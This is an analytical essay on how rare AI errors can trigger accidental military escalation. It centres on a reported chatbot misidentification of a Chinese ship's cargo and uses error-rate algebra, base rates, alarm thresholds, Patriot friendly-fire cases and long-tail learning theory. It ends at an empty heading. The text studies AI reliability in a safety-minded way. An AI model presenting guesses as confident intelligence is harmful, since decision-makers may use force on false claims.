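# Average accuracy, rare errors and the risk of accidental escalation by AI systems

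## How one misjudgment can start a conflict

Accidental escalation is an unintended rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It often begins when one state mistakes a harmless act for a hostile one, or a false report for a true one, and responds with force. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help form the beliefs they act on, and AI systems make mistakes, as people do. A system that is right more often than the people it assists should cause fewer mistaken clashes, which is a serious reason to expect better AI to make accidental war less likely. But a single wrong answer could start a war, and a system can improve at nearly everything while staying just as unreliable in the few judgments where an error would lead to shooting. It is hard to tell how much this matters, partly because such rare errors are hard to count.

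### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes a possible example. According to the article, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that components of a nuclear weapons program were on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the military began planning its response.

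The report had started as a question to a chatbot. According to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynetnews' retelling of CNN's account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, had received intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst entered it into the chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as weapons components. Everything that followed depended on that error. In the Indian Express's version, the analyst supplied the mixture of secret and public material, while in other versions the system assembled it. This affects where the error came from, because the software, rather than a person, may have chosen the evidence.

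The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This added no evidence, but it made the claim look more reliable because, as Ynetnews points out, military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. The analyst sent out the report, although its claim was a chatbot's guess about a cargo list.

The military then prepared to intercept the ship, though how far it went is slightly less certain than the headlines suggest. According to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four people told CNN that the military moved toward an interception, and two people, possibly among those four, said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Aircraft were already in the air when, shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They learned that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had misidentified the cargo,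 so they called the operation off. The Indian Express says "more experienced analysts" caught the error, a detail missing from the other accounts. It remains unclear what prompted the second look.

This account rests on sources CNN did not name. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN's questions. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. Their silence neither confirms nor denies the account. Ten days later, Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), published in The Intercept, still attributed the facts to CNN. The Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* qualifies its lesson with "if true", which is the right way to read the episode.

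Even if the account is accurate, it is incomplete. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is impossible to say how bad the chatbot's mistake was. Mistaking one precision-made metal part for another would be understandable, but mistaking furniture for weapons parts would be a more serious error. CNN also could not identify the tool or say whether it was a commercial or government product, though a former senior official told the network that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is unknown which checks the report passed through before it reached the people planning the operation, and whether the analyst had any idea that the interpretation was wrong.

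The claim in the headlines that the report "almost started a war" comes from an unnamed source, who was predicting what China would have done. China might only have protested. But an armed boarding of a Chinese ship during a regional war, based on a false accusation about nuclear weapons, could plausibly start a clash between two nuclear powers, and that is reason enough to study the episode.

### What kind of error it was

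The chatbot raised a *false alarm*, meaning it reported a threat that did not exist. The opposite error is a *miss*, the failure to report a real threat. The chatbot would have made this error if it had listed weapons components on the ship as pump parts. At a given level of skill, a system that makes fewer errors of one kind usually makes more of the other. If it is set to flag every doubtful crate, it will miss few weapons parts but put many innocent ships under suspicion. Both kinds of error can contribute to a conflict, because a false alarm can prompt a response to a threat that does not exist, and a miss can leave a government to discover a real threat late, with little time to think.

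Most judgments, right or wrong, could never lead to fighting. A *critical case* is a judgment in which an error could start or widen an armed conflict. The judgment about the ship's manifest was critical because the ship was Chinese, a war was on, and armed forces stood ready to act on the answer. If a customs officer asked the same question about the same crates on an ordinary working day, a wrong answer would delay the shipper by a week. A chatbot that sees only the manifest can't tell for sure which situation it is in, and the analyst may not have known either.

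A *tail error* is a rare error with extreme consequences, which in this setting means an error in a critical case. The name comes from statistics, where the tails of a distribution are its far ends, the home of rare and extreme values. *Tail reliability* is how seldom a system makes such errors. The ship incident was also a *near miss*, an error that someone caught before it did the harm it could have done. (Despite the name, a near miss has nothing to do with a miss in the sense above. This one was a false alarm.)

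*Escalation* is any rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it is accidental when nobody intended it. Had the operation gone ahead, American commanders would have intended the boarding, but the resulting fight with China would have been accidental because neither government had set out to have one. People can cause this kind of escalation by acting sensibly on false information, even if no weapon malfunctions and no machine acts alone.

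*Average accuracy* is the share of a system's judgments that are correct. Each judgment counts equally, so the misread manifest lowers the average by the same amount as a wrong date in the minutes of a meeting.

### One error among how many?

The Pentagon has published usage figures that seem to offer a start on estimating how often such errors happen. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, to troops, civilian staff and contractors. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from the War Department, as the Defense Department is now called, reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the platform within five months and generated tens of millions of prompts. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a post by one of the department's offices that put the number of prompts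 at more than 57 million by May. That is about 44 prompts per person, or roughly two a week.

Use has grown since, though the reported figures are hard to reconcile and reliable only to an order of magnitude. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that a deputy undersecretary of defense said in September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it more or less daily. A day later, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer spoke of up to 2 million users a week, more than his colleague's total. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* had already reported 1.5 million *daily* users in the summer, about three times the daily figure in Harper.

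One known error in 57 million prompts doesn't establish an error rate, for several reasons. The average accuracy calculated from these figures, about 99.999998 percent, is therefore meaningless, although it would be a superb record for any instrument or person.

The error may not have come from GenAI.mil. The War Department describes the platform's tools as certified for controlled unclassified information, while the ship analysis drew on secret signals intelligence. Harper reported that in September the department still described extending frontier models to secret and top secret networks as a future step. If the analyst followed the rules, the chatbot was probably not GenAI.mil. Other candidates include Anthropic's Claude, which the US military had used before the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI, according to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026).

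The count of errors is no better, because the figure of one covers only the cases that four people chose to describe to CNN. According to Outlook India, a source told CNN that AI "hallucinations", false statements that sound credible, had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. Nobody has said publicly how many there were or how serious they were. No count includes errors that nobody noticed. The Pentagon could reduce this uncertainty, but The Next Web found that it had disclosed no error rates or accuracy figures for GenAI.mil.

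Personnel use the platform mainly for administrative work, such as job descriptions, meeting notes, budgets and reports to Congress. A hundred million good job descriptions would give a commander very little evidence of how the same model reads a cargo list in wartime. The risk of conflict depends on how many critical cases come up and how often the system fails in them, and the usage figures include neither number.

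With tens of millions of prompts in a few months, even if only a very small share are consequential, that can still be a large number. But the incident does not show that AI made matters worse. Analysts were misreading manifests long before chatbots existed, and CNN's account includes no comparison with an analyst working unaided.

### Where militaries use AI judgments

Reading a manifest is part of *intelligence*, which means turning scattered information into claims about the facts. Intelligence is one of four broad areas in which an AI judgment can reach someone with the power to use force.

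A second is *warning*, which means deciding from radar, satellites and other sensors whether an attack is under way. The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, judged it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear applications of AI. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that this does not address a less understood problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information in front of them. The ship incident closely fits that description. Humans made every decision in it, so a rule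 reserving the decision to humans would have made no difference.

*Targeting*, the choice of what to strike, already moves so fast that there is little time to recheck targets. Software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, according to Military Times, which cites The Washington Post. One site on the target lists was a school. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. If that is correct, much of the fault lay in an old record, which better software alone would not have updated. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who worked on the Pentagon's early AI projects, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports.

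The last area is advice, in which a system summarizes a situation for a commander or proposes a response. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (date from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The War Department says the models will speed up the synthesis of data and "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". Critical cases will presumably be more common there than among the job descriptions.

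In practice the four areas overlap. The analyst requested the chatbot's reading of a manifest as intelligence work, and soon afterwards it nearly became the basis of a military operation. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how anyone must verify AI-generated information before operational use. Several people between the analyst and the aircraft were in a position to stop the false report, but how well such a chain protects against errors depends on whether its members check the evidence or trust one another. Veteran intelligence officials also described pressure to produce reports faster and said that some younger analysts rely on the tools without enough scrutiny. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that there is "risk in everything" and that GenAI.mil has guardrails. He also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training, according to DefenseScoop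 (2026), when the platform had around 1.5 million users.

A better model is one obvious remedy, but it is unclear whether a better one would have made the error in the ship incident less likely, or only the millions of harmless errors around it. Telling a weapons component from an ordinary industrial part takes knowledge, so a model with more engineering knowledge should confuse the two less often. It might also be more likely to report that a manifest does not contain enough information to decide. The War Department makes a related claim for GenAI.mil, that checking answers against web searches "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". But the chatbot in the ship incident also had outside sources to draw on, and it still made the error. Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers. Those scores have risen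 quickly, but each is an average over questions that someone thought to write down, and a disputed cargo on a Chinese ship in a war zone is unlikely to be among them. A stronger model would also have written a more persuasive report, and readers would have had more reason to trust it.

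## Why average accuracy does not determine the risk

Benchmark scores measure how often a system makes errors, but the risk of accidental war also depends on the situations in which it makes them. Suppose a military uses an AI system for N judgments a year, each in some situation s. Let e(s) be the system's error rate in that situation and c(s) the chance that an error there leads to conflict. c(s) is practically zero for a wrong date in meeting minutes. It is probably small for a mistake about the cargo of a Chinese ship in wartime, but much larger than for the minutes.

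A judgment triggers a conflict only if the system gets it wrong and the error then leads to fighting. The probability of both is e(s) × c(s). The mean of this product over all the judgments, multiplied by their number, is the yearly total:

Expected number of conflict-triggering errors = N × mean of e(s)c(s)

The formula holds even if the errors are connected with one another, because expected numbers always add up.

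Average accuracy is 1 minus the mean of e, so it fixes the mean of e and nothing else in the formula. That would be enough if the mean of a product were always the product of the means, but it isn't. The gap between them is the *covariance*, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Cov(e, c) is defined as the mean of (e − mean e)(c − mean c). Multiplying out the brackets leaves the mean of ec minus (mean e)(mean c), and therefore:

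Mean of ec = (mean e)(mean c) + Cov(e, c)

The mean of c depends on what work the military gives the system and what people do with its answers. The covariance is positive if the system errs more often where errors are dangerous, and negative if it errs less often there. Two systems that do the same work with the same average accuracy can therefore carry very different risks.

### A more accurate system with twice the risk

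Suppose a military needs one million judgments a year, of which 100 are critical. System A errs in 5 percent of the routine cases and 10 percent of the critical ones. System B errs in 1 percent of the routine cases and 20 percent of the critical ones. Suppose also that one in 1,000 critical errors leads to conflict and that routine errors never do.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 999,900 routine cases | 49,995 | 9,999 |
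| Errors in 100 critical cases | 10 | 20 |
| Average accuracy | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| N × (mean e)(mean c) | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| N × Cov(e, c) | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| Expected conflicts a year | 0.010 | 0.020 |

System B makes about a fifth as many errors as system A, but its yearly risk of starting a conflict is about 2 percent, compared with 1 percent for A. The part of the risk that depends on average accuracy is a fifth as large for B, but the covariance is nearly four times as large, which more than offsets the reduction.

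The critical cases are too few to affect the score noticeably. If system B failed in all 100 of them, its average accuracy would still round to 99.0 percent. A benchmark would probably not reveal the problem either. If a developer drew 10,000 test items at random from the year's judgments, the test would contain one critical case on average, and there is a 37 percent chance (0.9999 to the power of 10,000) that it would contain none. System B would also usually get a critical case right, so the chance that it would make any critical error on the test is only about 18 percent. A developer can write critical cases on purpose, but measuring a low error rate takes a great many of them.

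*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes a machine like system B. It argues that armed forces would find it almost impossible to resist using computers that follow protocol more reliably than people do. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, did not follow protocol. Some analysts speculate that a computer in his place might have started a nuclear war. Nobody can test that, but a machine could perform better than Petrov on every ordinary shift and still do worse on that one.

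One objection is that the example is contrived, since system B gets worse at the cases that matter. Most improvements should not work like that. If a new model cuts every e(s) by the same factor, the mean of ec falls by that factor too, and so does the risk. A system that erred in 1 percent of routine cases and 2 percent of critical ones would make one-fifth as many errors as A in both, and its yearly risk would be 0.2 percent. There is good reason to expect similar improvements across cases, because critical and routine cases often require the same skills. For example, the names of machine parts mean the same on a Chinese ship in a war zone as on a quiet dock.

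Risk can fall even when the improvement is uneven. Suppose the routine error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, while the critical error rate falls only from 10 percent to 8 percent. The gain in safety is then much smaller than the gain in average accuracy suggests, but the risk still falls by a fifth. Risk rises alongside average accuracy only if the system gets worse in critical cases or people use it differently.

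Developers sometimes make a system worse in one area while improving it in another. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that current techniques for making AI more robust tend to involve such trade-offs. But this shows only that uneven improvement is possible. Researchers have to measure how error rates in critical cases change as models improve, because they can't derive this from the algebra.

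### More judgments can cancel a lower error rate

Even a uniform improvement may not reduce the total risk if the military also gives the system more work. Let q be the mean of ec, which is the chance that a judgment picked at random leads to conflict. If the judgments are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one conflict is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

For system A, q is one in 100 million, so a million judgments a year give a risk of about 1 percent. A risk this small is nearly equal to N × q, so doubling either the number of judgments or the error rate roughly doubles it. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one conflict grows to almost 10 percent over a decade and about 40 percent over fifty years.

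The system that is one-fifth as likely as A to err in every situation might be so cheap and convenient that the military uses it for five million judgments instead of one million. If the share of critical cases stays the same, the risk is then back at 1 percent. With ten million judgments it is 2 percent, twice the risk with A.

More use of AI does not always mean more critical cases. If the extra four million judgments are all job descriptions, the mean of c falls as N rises and the risk stays the same. GenAI.mil's users mostly give it such work, so its rapid growth is weak evidence of growing danger. The number of critical cases also stays the same if a machine takes over judgments that people were already making. But it rises if analysts who used to examine only suspicious ships start running every manifest in the region through a chatbot, because each additional manifest is a new opportunity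 for a false alarm.

Assuming that errors are independent is also a simplification. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake when given the same kind of case. This doesn't change the expected number of conflict-triggering errors, but they occur in clusters. The chance of at least one such error is therefore lower than the formula gives, and the chance of several at once is higher.

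Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied similar arithmetic to nuclear war in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They treated false alarms in the American and Russian warning systems as events that occur at random at some average rate. They combined this rate with the probability of a crisis and the probability that leaders would mistake a false alarm for an attack. The last probability plays much the same part as c(s). The reliability of the model's estimates depends on the records used to make them, and Barrett and colleagues note in an appendix that little public data exists on how often officers in either country have had to confer about an alarm.

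### Why most alarms of an attack are false

Attacks are extremely rare compared with the harmless events that resemble them, so an alarm is much weaker evidence of an attack than the detector's accuracy suggests. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) illustrates this with the search for radio signals from other civilizations. Suppose that 10 signals in a million are artificial, and that a program classifies 99.9 percent of signals of either kind correctly. It will find practically all of the 10, but it will also flag about 1,000 natural signals by mistake, so only about 1 percent of the signals it flags are artificial. People who expect the figure to be 99.9 percent have ignored the *base rate*, which is the proportion of all signals that are artificial.

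The general formula is Bayes' rule. For an attack warning it reads:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

If a warning system classifies 100,000 events a year, such as rocket tests, meteors and reflections of sunlight, and a real attack comes once a century, the base rate is one attack in 10 million events. If the system is 99.9 percent accurate for both attacks and harmless events, it raises about 100 false alarms a year. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is then about 1 in 10,000.

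Average accuracy is an especially poor guide here. A broken detector that never gave an alarm would make only one error in 10 million events, missing the attack. Its average accuracy would be 99.99999 percent, far higher than the working detector's.

The base rate also changes with politics. If a crisis makes an attack a thousand times more likely, an alarm from the same detector has about a 9 percent chance of being real. Leaders are right to take such alarms more seriously, but ten out of eleven are still false, and the crisis has frightened the people receiving them.

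In 1979 a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defense command, and the warning network reported a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were skeptical from the start, partly because tensions with the Soviet Union were low. They also contacted the radar sites, which showed nothing unusual. A real attack was unlikely at the time, which helped the officers reason correctly, but this would have helped less had tensions been higher. Frequent false alarms can also make officers careless, so that they may ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, later complained of a "complacency" about false alerts that disturbed him.

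### Where to set the alarm

A military that gets too many false alarms can make the detector harder to trigger. Most detectors give each event a score and sound the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising it trades false alarms for misses. For the imaginary detector above, if the scores of harmless events and of attacks follow two bell curves of equal width, the choices look like this:

| Threshold | False alarms | Attacks missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
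|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1,000 a year | 0.006% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Low | 100 a year | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| High | 1 a year | 2.8% | 1 in 100 |
| Very high | 1 a century | 16% | about 1 in 2 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one cuts total errors by 99 percent and raises average accuracy from 99.9 to 99.999 percent, but it also makes the detector 28 times as likely to miss an attack. A developer who tunes a system for average accuracy could therefore produce something like system B unintentionally. Whether the total risk goes up depends on how dangerous a miss is compared with a hundred false alarms.

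A more capable detector eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. If it moved the two bell curves 30 percent further apart, it could sound one false alarm a year and miss fewer than 1 attack in 10,000. This is the best technical argument for putting better AI into warning systems, and it is a strong one. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and both kinds of error can lead to escalation.

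On 3 and 6 June 1980, NORAD's computers produced false alerts of a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that an airborne command post taxied into position for an emergency takeoff before officers suspended the alert. They suspended it because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memo that bombers on the ground were vulnerable, so their crews had to go to a higher state of alert on *any* indication of incoming missiles.

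The United States had set a very low threshold for this first step because it feared missing an attack, and a much higher one for irreversible actions. Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information, as Time reported when the memo became public. The higher threshold is a good way to keep c(s) small, if it works. But Brown was the official responsible for the system, and Carter had no way to test his assurance.

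Even a reversible precaution, such as starting bombers' engines, can look threatening to an opponent who doesn't know the reason for it. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such fear could lead two rational opponents into war, with each fearing an attack partly because the other did. If such fears do compound, a state that lowers its alarm threshold to avoid missing an attack may lead its opponent to do the same, making false alarms more likely on both sides.

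When a warning system misses an attack, deaths that a warning might have prevented can push a government toward a heavier response. On 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, a drone hit an American command center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026) carries the Associated Press's account of the Army investigation, and Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded. This miss did not start the war, which had already begun.

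By the next morning, the opposite error had occurred in Kuwait, where Kuwaiti forces mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemies and shot them down. All six crew members ejected safely. The cause is still disputed. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot missile battery. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to Newsbomb's Greek report *WSJ*, which adds that Reuters could not verify their account. Neither explanation establishes that AI was at fault, but the two days do show that a military at war has to guard against both kinds of error.

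The choice also depends on the time available. In the model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), an analyst deciding when to alert a superior must weigh both errors against the time that the response plans require. Waiting usually brings better evidence but leaves less time to use it. Governments can ease this time pressure. Barrett and colleagues found that keeping missile submarines further from the other country's coast, which gives its leaders more time to decide, would reduce the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, as would lowering alert levels part of the time. They cautioned that both measures need further study because they could affect other risks, including that of a deliberate attack.

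### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved most of these problems. In eleven days, batteries of the Patriot, a ground-based American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets and killed three people. The Patriot's software followed programmed rules and had not learned from data as current AI models do, but it classified what the radar detected, and crews acted on the classification.

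The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, as it began its descent. The programmers had written "very broad" criteria to cover such missiles worldwide, which amounts to a low alarm threshold. The Tornado should have identified itself automatically by radio, but its transponder had probably lost power without the aircrew's knowledge. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler backup signal, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had trained to react fast and trust the system, with little practice at recognizing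 false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired. On 2 April, a Patriot nevertheless destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to FlightGlobal. Interference between radars had created a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires by itself. The standby rule should have lowered the chance that a false track would kill someone, but it depended on an officer under pressure knowing which mode the batteries were in.

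The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and 60 Patriot fire units. It concluded that the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions", and that even very unlikely failures "could result" in friendly-fire shootings. Its full report is classified, but the public figures are consistent with that estimate. If each unit had one opportunity to observe each flight, there were about 2.5 million possible observations.

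Whether very improbable failures became likely depends on how improbable they were. At a failure rate of one in a million per observation, the chance of at least one failure in 2.5 million observations is about 92 percent, but at one in 100 million it is between 2 and 3 percent. The Board did not go quite so far as to find that such failures became likely, though commentators sometimes read it that way.

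Two mistaken shootings in 2.5 million observations would be an average accuracy of 99.9999 percent. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of the human side of the system, divides the same two errors by the number of times American batteries opened fire. They did so 11 times, nine of them against real missiles, so 18 percent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. Both figures are correct, but the second better reflects the danger to friendly pilots.

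Both can be true because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles against those 41,000 flights and gave the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1 (it was closer to 4,600 to 1). With so few real targets, a handful of false alarms was enough to make up a large share of the shots. *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, who said the coalition controlled the skies, so "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British."

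Other false alarms came close to killing people. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes an account of several allied crews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them and had to maneuver and make frantic calls to get it to stop. One F-16 pilot mistook the radar targeting him for an enemy battery's and fired at it, so one false alarm had caused another. Both sides belonged to the same coalition and could sort the matter out afterwards, which two hostile states might not have managed.

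The Patriot's good reputation was part of the problem. Hawley reports that tests had already revealed the software's tendency to misclassify objects, but the Army never fully fixed it or taught crews about it. After the system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the prevailing culture was "trusting the system without question." A good record can raise c(s), because people who expect the machine to be right let more of its errors through. If a new system makes half as many errors in every situation, but its users become so trusting that each error is twice as likely to lead to fighting, the risk is the same as before.

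The most serious objection to calculating the risk this way is that the causes of accidents affect one another and change over time. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reexamined the loss of the Tornado using the ideas of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that risk estimates go wrong when they treat causes as separate and unchanging. Organizations tend to become less safe as habits loosen and missions change. The formula still holds for whatever values e(s) and c(s) have in a given year. But an analyst who measures a new model's error rate and uses a value of c(s) from when the old model was in use will get the wrong answer, and will probably underestimate the risk if people have come to trust the new model more.

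## Situations too rare to be learned well

Learned systems tend to make more errors in situations that were rare in their training data, and many critical situations are rare in this way. For example, few cargo lists concern a Chinese ship in a war zone. This is a reason to expect e(s) and c(s) to be high together, as they were in system B, although most rare situations are harmless.

Developers train most AI systems by minimizing a *loss*, a number that measures how far the system's outputs are from the correct ones. The training program averages the loss over many examples and adjusts the system to bring the average down. If p(s) is the share of examples that belong to situation type s, and L(s) is the mean loss on them, then:

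Average loss = sum over all types of p(s) × L(s)

Suppose one type of situation makes up a tenth of the examples and another makes up 1 in 100,000. Cutting the error rate in the common type by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the overall error rate by 0.01 points. If the system has always failed in the rare type, eliminating all those errors lowers it by only 0.001 points. The slight improvement in the common type therefore counts ten times as much in training, however dangerous the rare errors are, because the formula doesn't include the danger c(s).

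A developer can give dangerous examples more weight in training, but counting one example a thousand times does not produce a thousand different examples. The system will learn to get that one right and may still fail on the next case of the same type.

The shortage of examples is probably the larger problem. Modern neural networks have so many adjustable parameters that they can usually fit both common and rare examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that they typically reach 95 to 100 percent accuracy on their training data, even when accuracy on new data is only 50 to 80 percent. He argues that the main obstacle is too little data on rare and atypical cases.

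### Learning from a single example

The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but common as a group. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). A car will regularly encounter situations this odd, even if it never encounters that particular one.

Feldman models each category in a dataset as a mixture of such types. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, in the open or in foliage, from near and far. In a dataset of n examples, some types will appear exactly once. The other examples may not reveal the correct label for such a case, so the system has to memorize it. Feldman measures memorization of an example as the difference between two probabilities:

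P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it)

A large difference, such as 0.5 or more, means that the system gets the example right mainly because it was in the training data.

Whether memorizing an example helps with future cases depends on how common its type is. If about one case in n belongs to that type, where n is the number of training examples, more such cases will probably turn up and remembering the first will help. If the type is far rarer, the benefit is negligible. But a system that has seen a type only once cannot tell how rare it is, so it must memorize both kinds to get close to the lowest possible average error. Feldman considers a training set of 50,000 examples from 50,000 types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are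 then the only one of their type. In a task with ten equally common categories, the best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and a system that failed to fit those single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and text support the theory, but that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble more typical datasets.

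A single example is weak support for a judgment that could start a war, because it may be mislabeled or may differ from the next case in some way that matters. In Feldman's theory, memorizing extremely rare types of example has negligible benefit, but the benefit is measured by average accuracy, and one of those types could be the critical case. His theory also helps explain why compressing a model so that it needs less computing power can hurt accuracy most on rare groups. A military could compress a model to fit on a drone and see little change in its overall score, even if the model had become less accurate on rare cases.

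Even so, a system does not always need an example of the exact situation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a system handle new combinations of their features. A model that has separately learned about Chinese shipping and centrifuge parts may be able to handle a manifest that involves both.

### How much the data never contained

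Some types will not appear in the training data even once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often they will come up, during their work on German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is:

Chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

If a developer has collected 10,000 cases and 300 types appear exactly once, about 3 percent of future cases will belong to types missing from the collection. This estimate comes from treating one of the collected cases as the next to arrive. Its type would be new to the other 9,999 only if it was the sole example, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 cases. Feldman's 17 percent can be read the same way, so about one new case in six would be of a type that his 50,000 examples did not include.

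More data reduces this share, but how quickly depends on the tail. With n cases, most types with a frequency well below 1/n remain unseen. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i^a, for some a greater than 1. The unseen types then start at a rank of roughly n^(1/a), and their combined frequency is proportional to n^(1/a − 1). When a is close to 1, the tail is heavy and this total hardly falls as n grows. In the table, the share starts at 3 percent for each tail. In the light tail, each type is a fixed percentage rarer than the one before.

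| Cases collected | Unseen share, light tail | Unseen share, a = 2 | Unseen share, a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 1 million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 10 million | 0.003% | 0.09% | 0.8% |

Reducing the unseen share to a tenth of its size takes ten times as much data with the light tail and 100,000 times as much with the heaviest one. In *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, the self-driving company Mobileye also argues that learning improves more slowly with data when the tail is heavy. Part of its argument is a conjecture, and the company has products to sell, but its conclusion agrees with the table.

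The estimate works best with heavy tails. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) explains that the estimate's error becomes small relative to the true share when the tail is heavy, but not for some light tails, and shows that no other method can succeed for every distribution. For power-law tails and their close relatives, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that hardly any estimator could approach the true value faster.

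The estimate is harder to apply to military judgments because someone has to decide what counts as a type. Every analyst has seen a "cargo list", but perhaps nobody has seen a "list of pump parts on a Chinese ship during a war with Iran". Feldman points out that the types that matter for a learned system need not match human categories. The estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, but in a crisis they may not.

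The unseen share is also not an error rate, since a system may judge an unfamiliar case correctly. It makes no distinction between harmless and dangerous types. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe car crashes to lottery jackpots, which are among the most important outcomes but are too rare to appear in a modest sample of tickets.

### Sunlight over Montana

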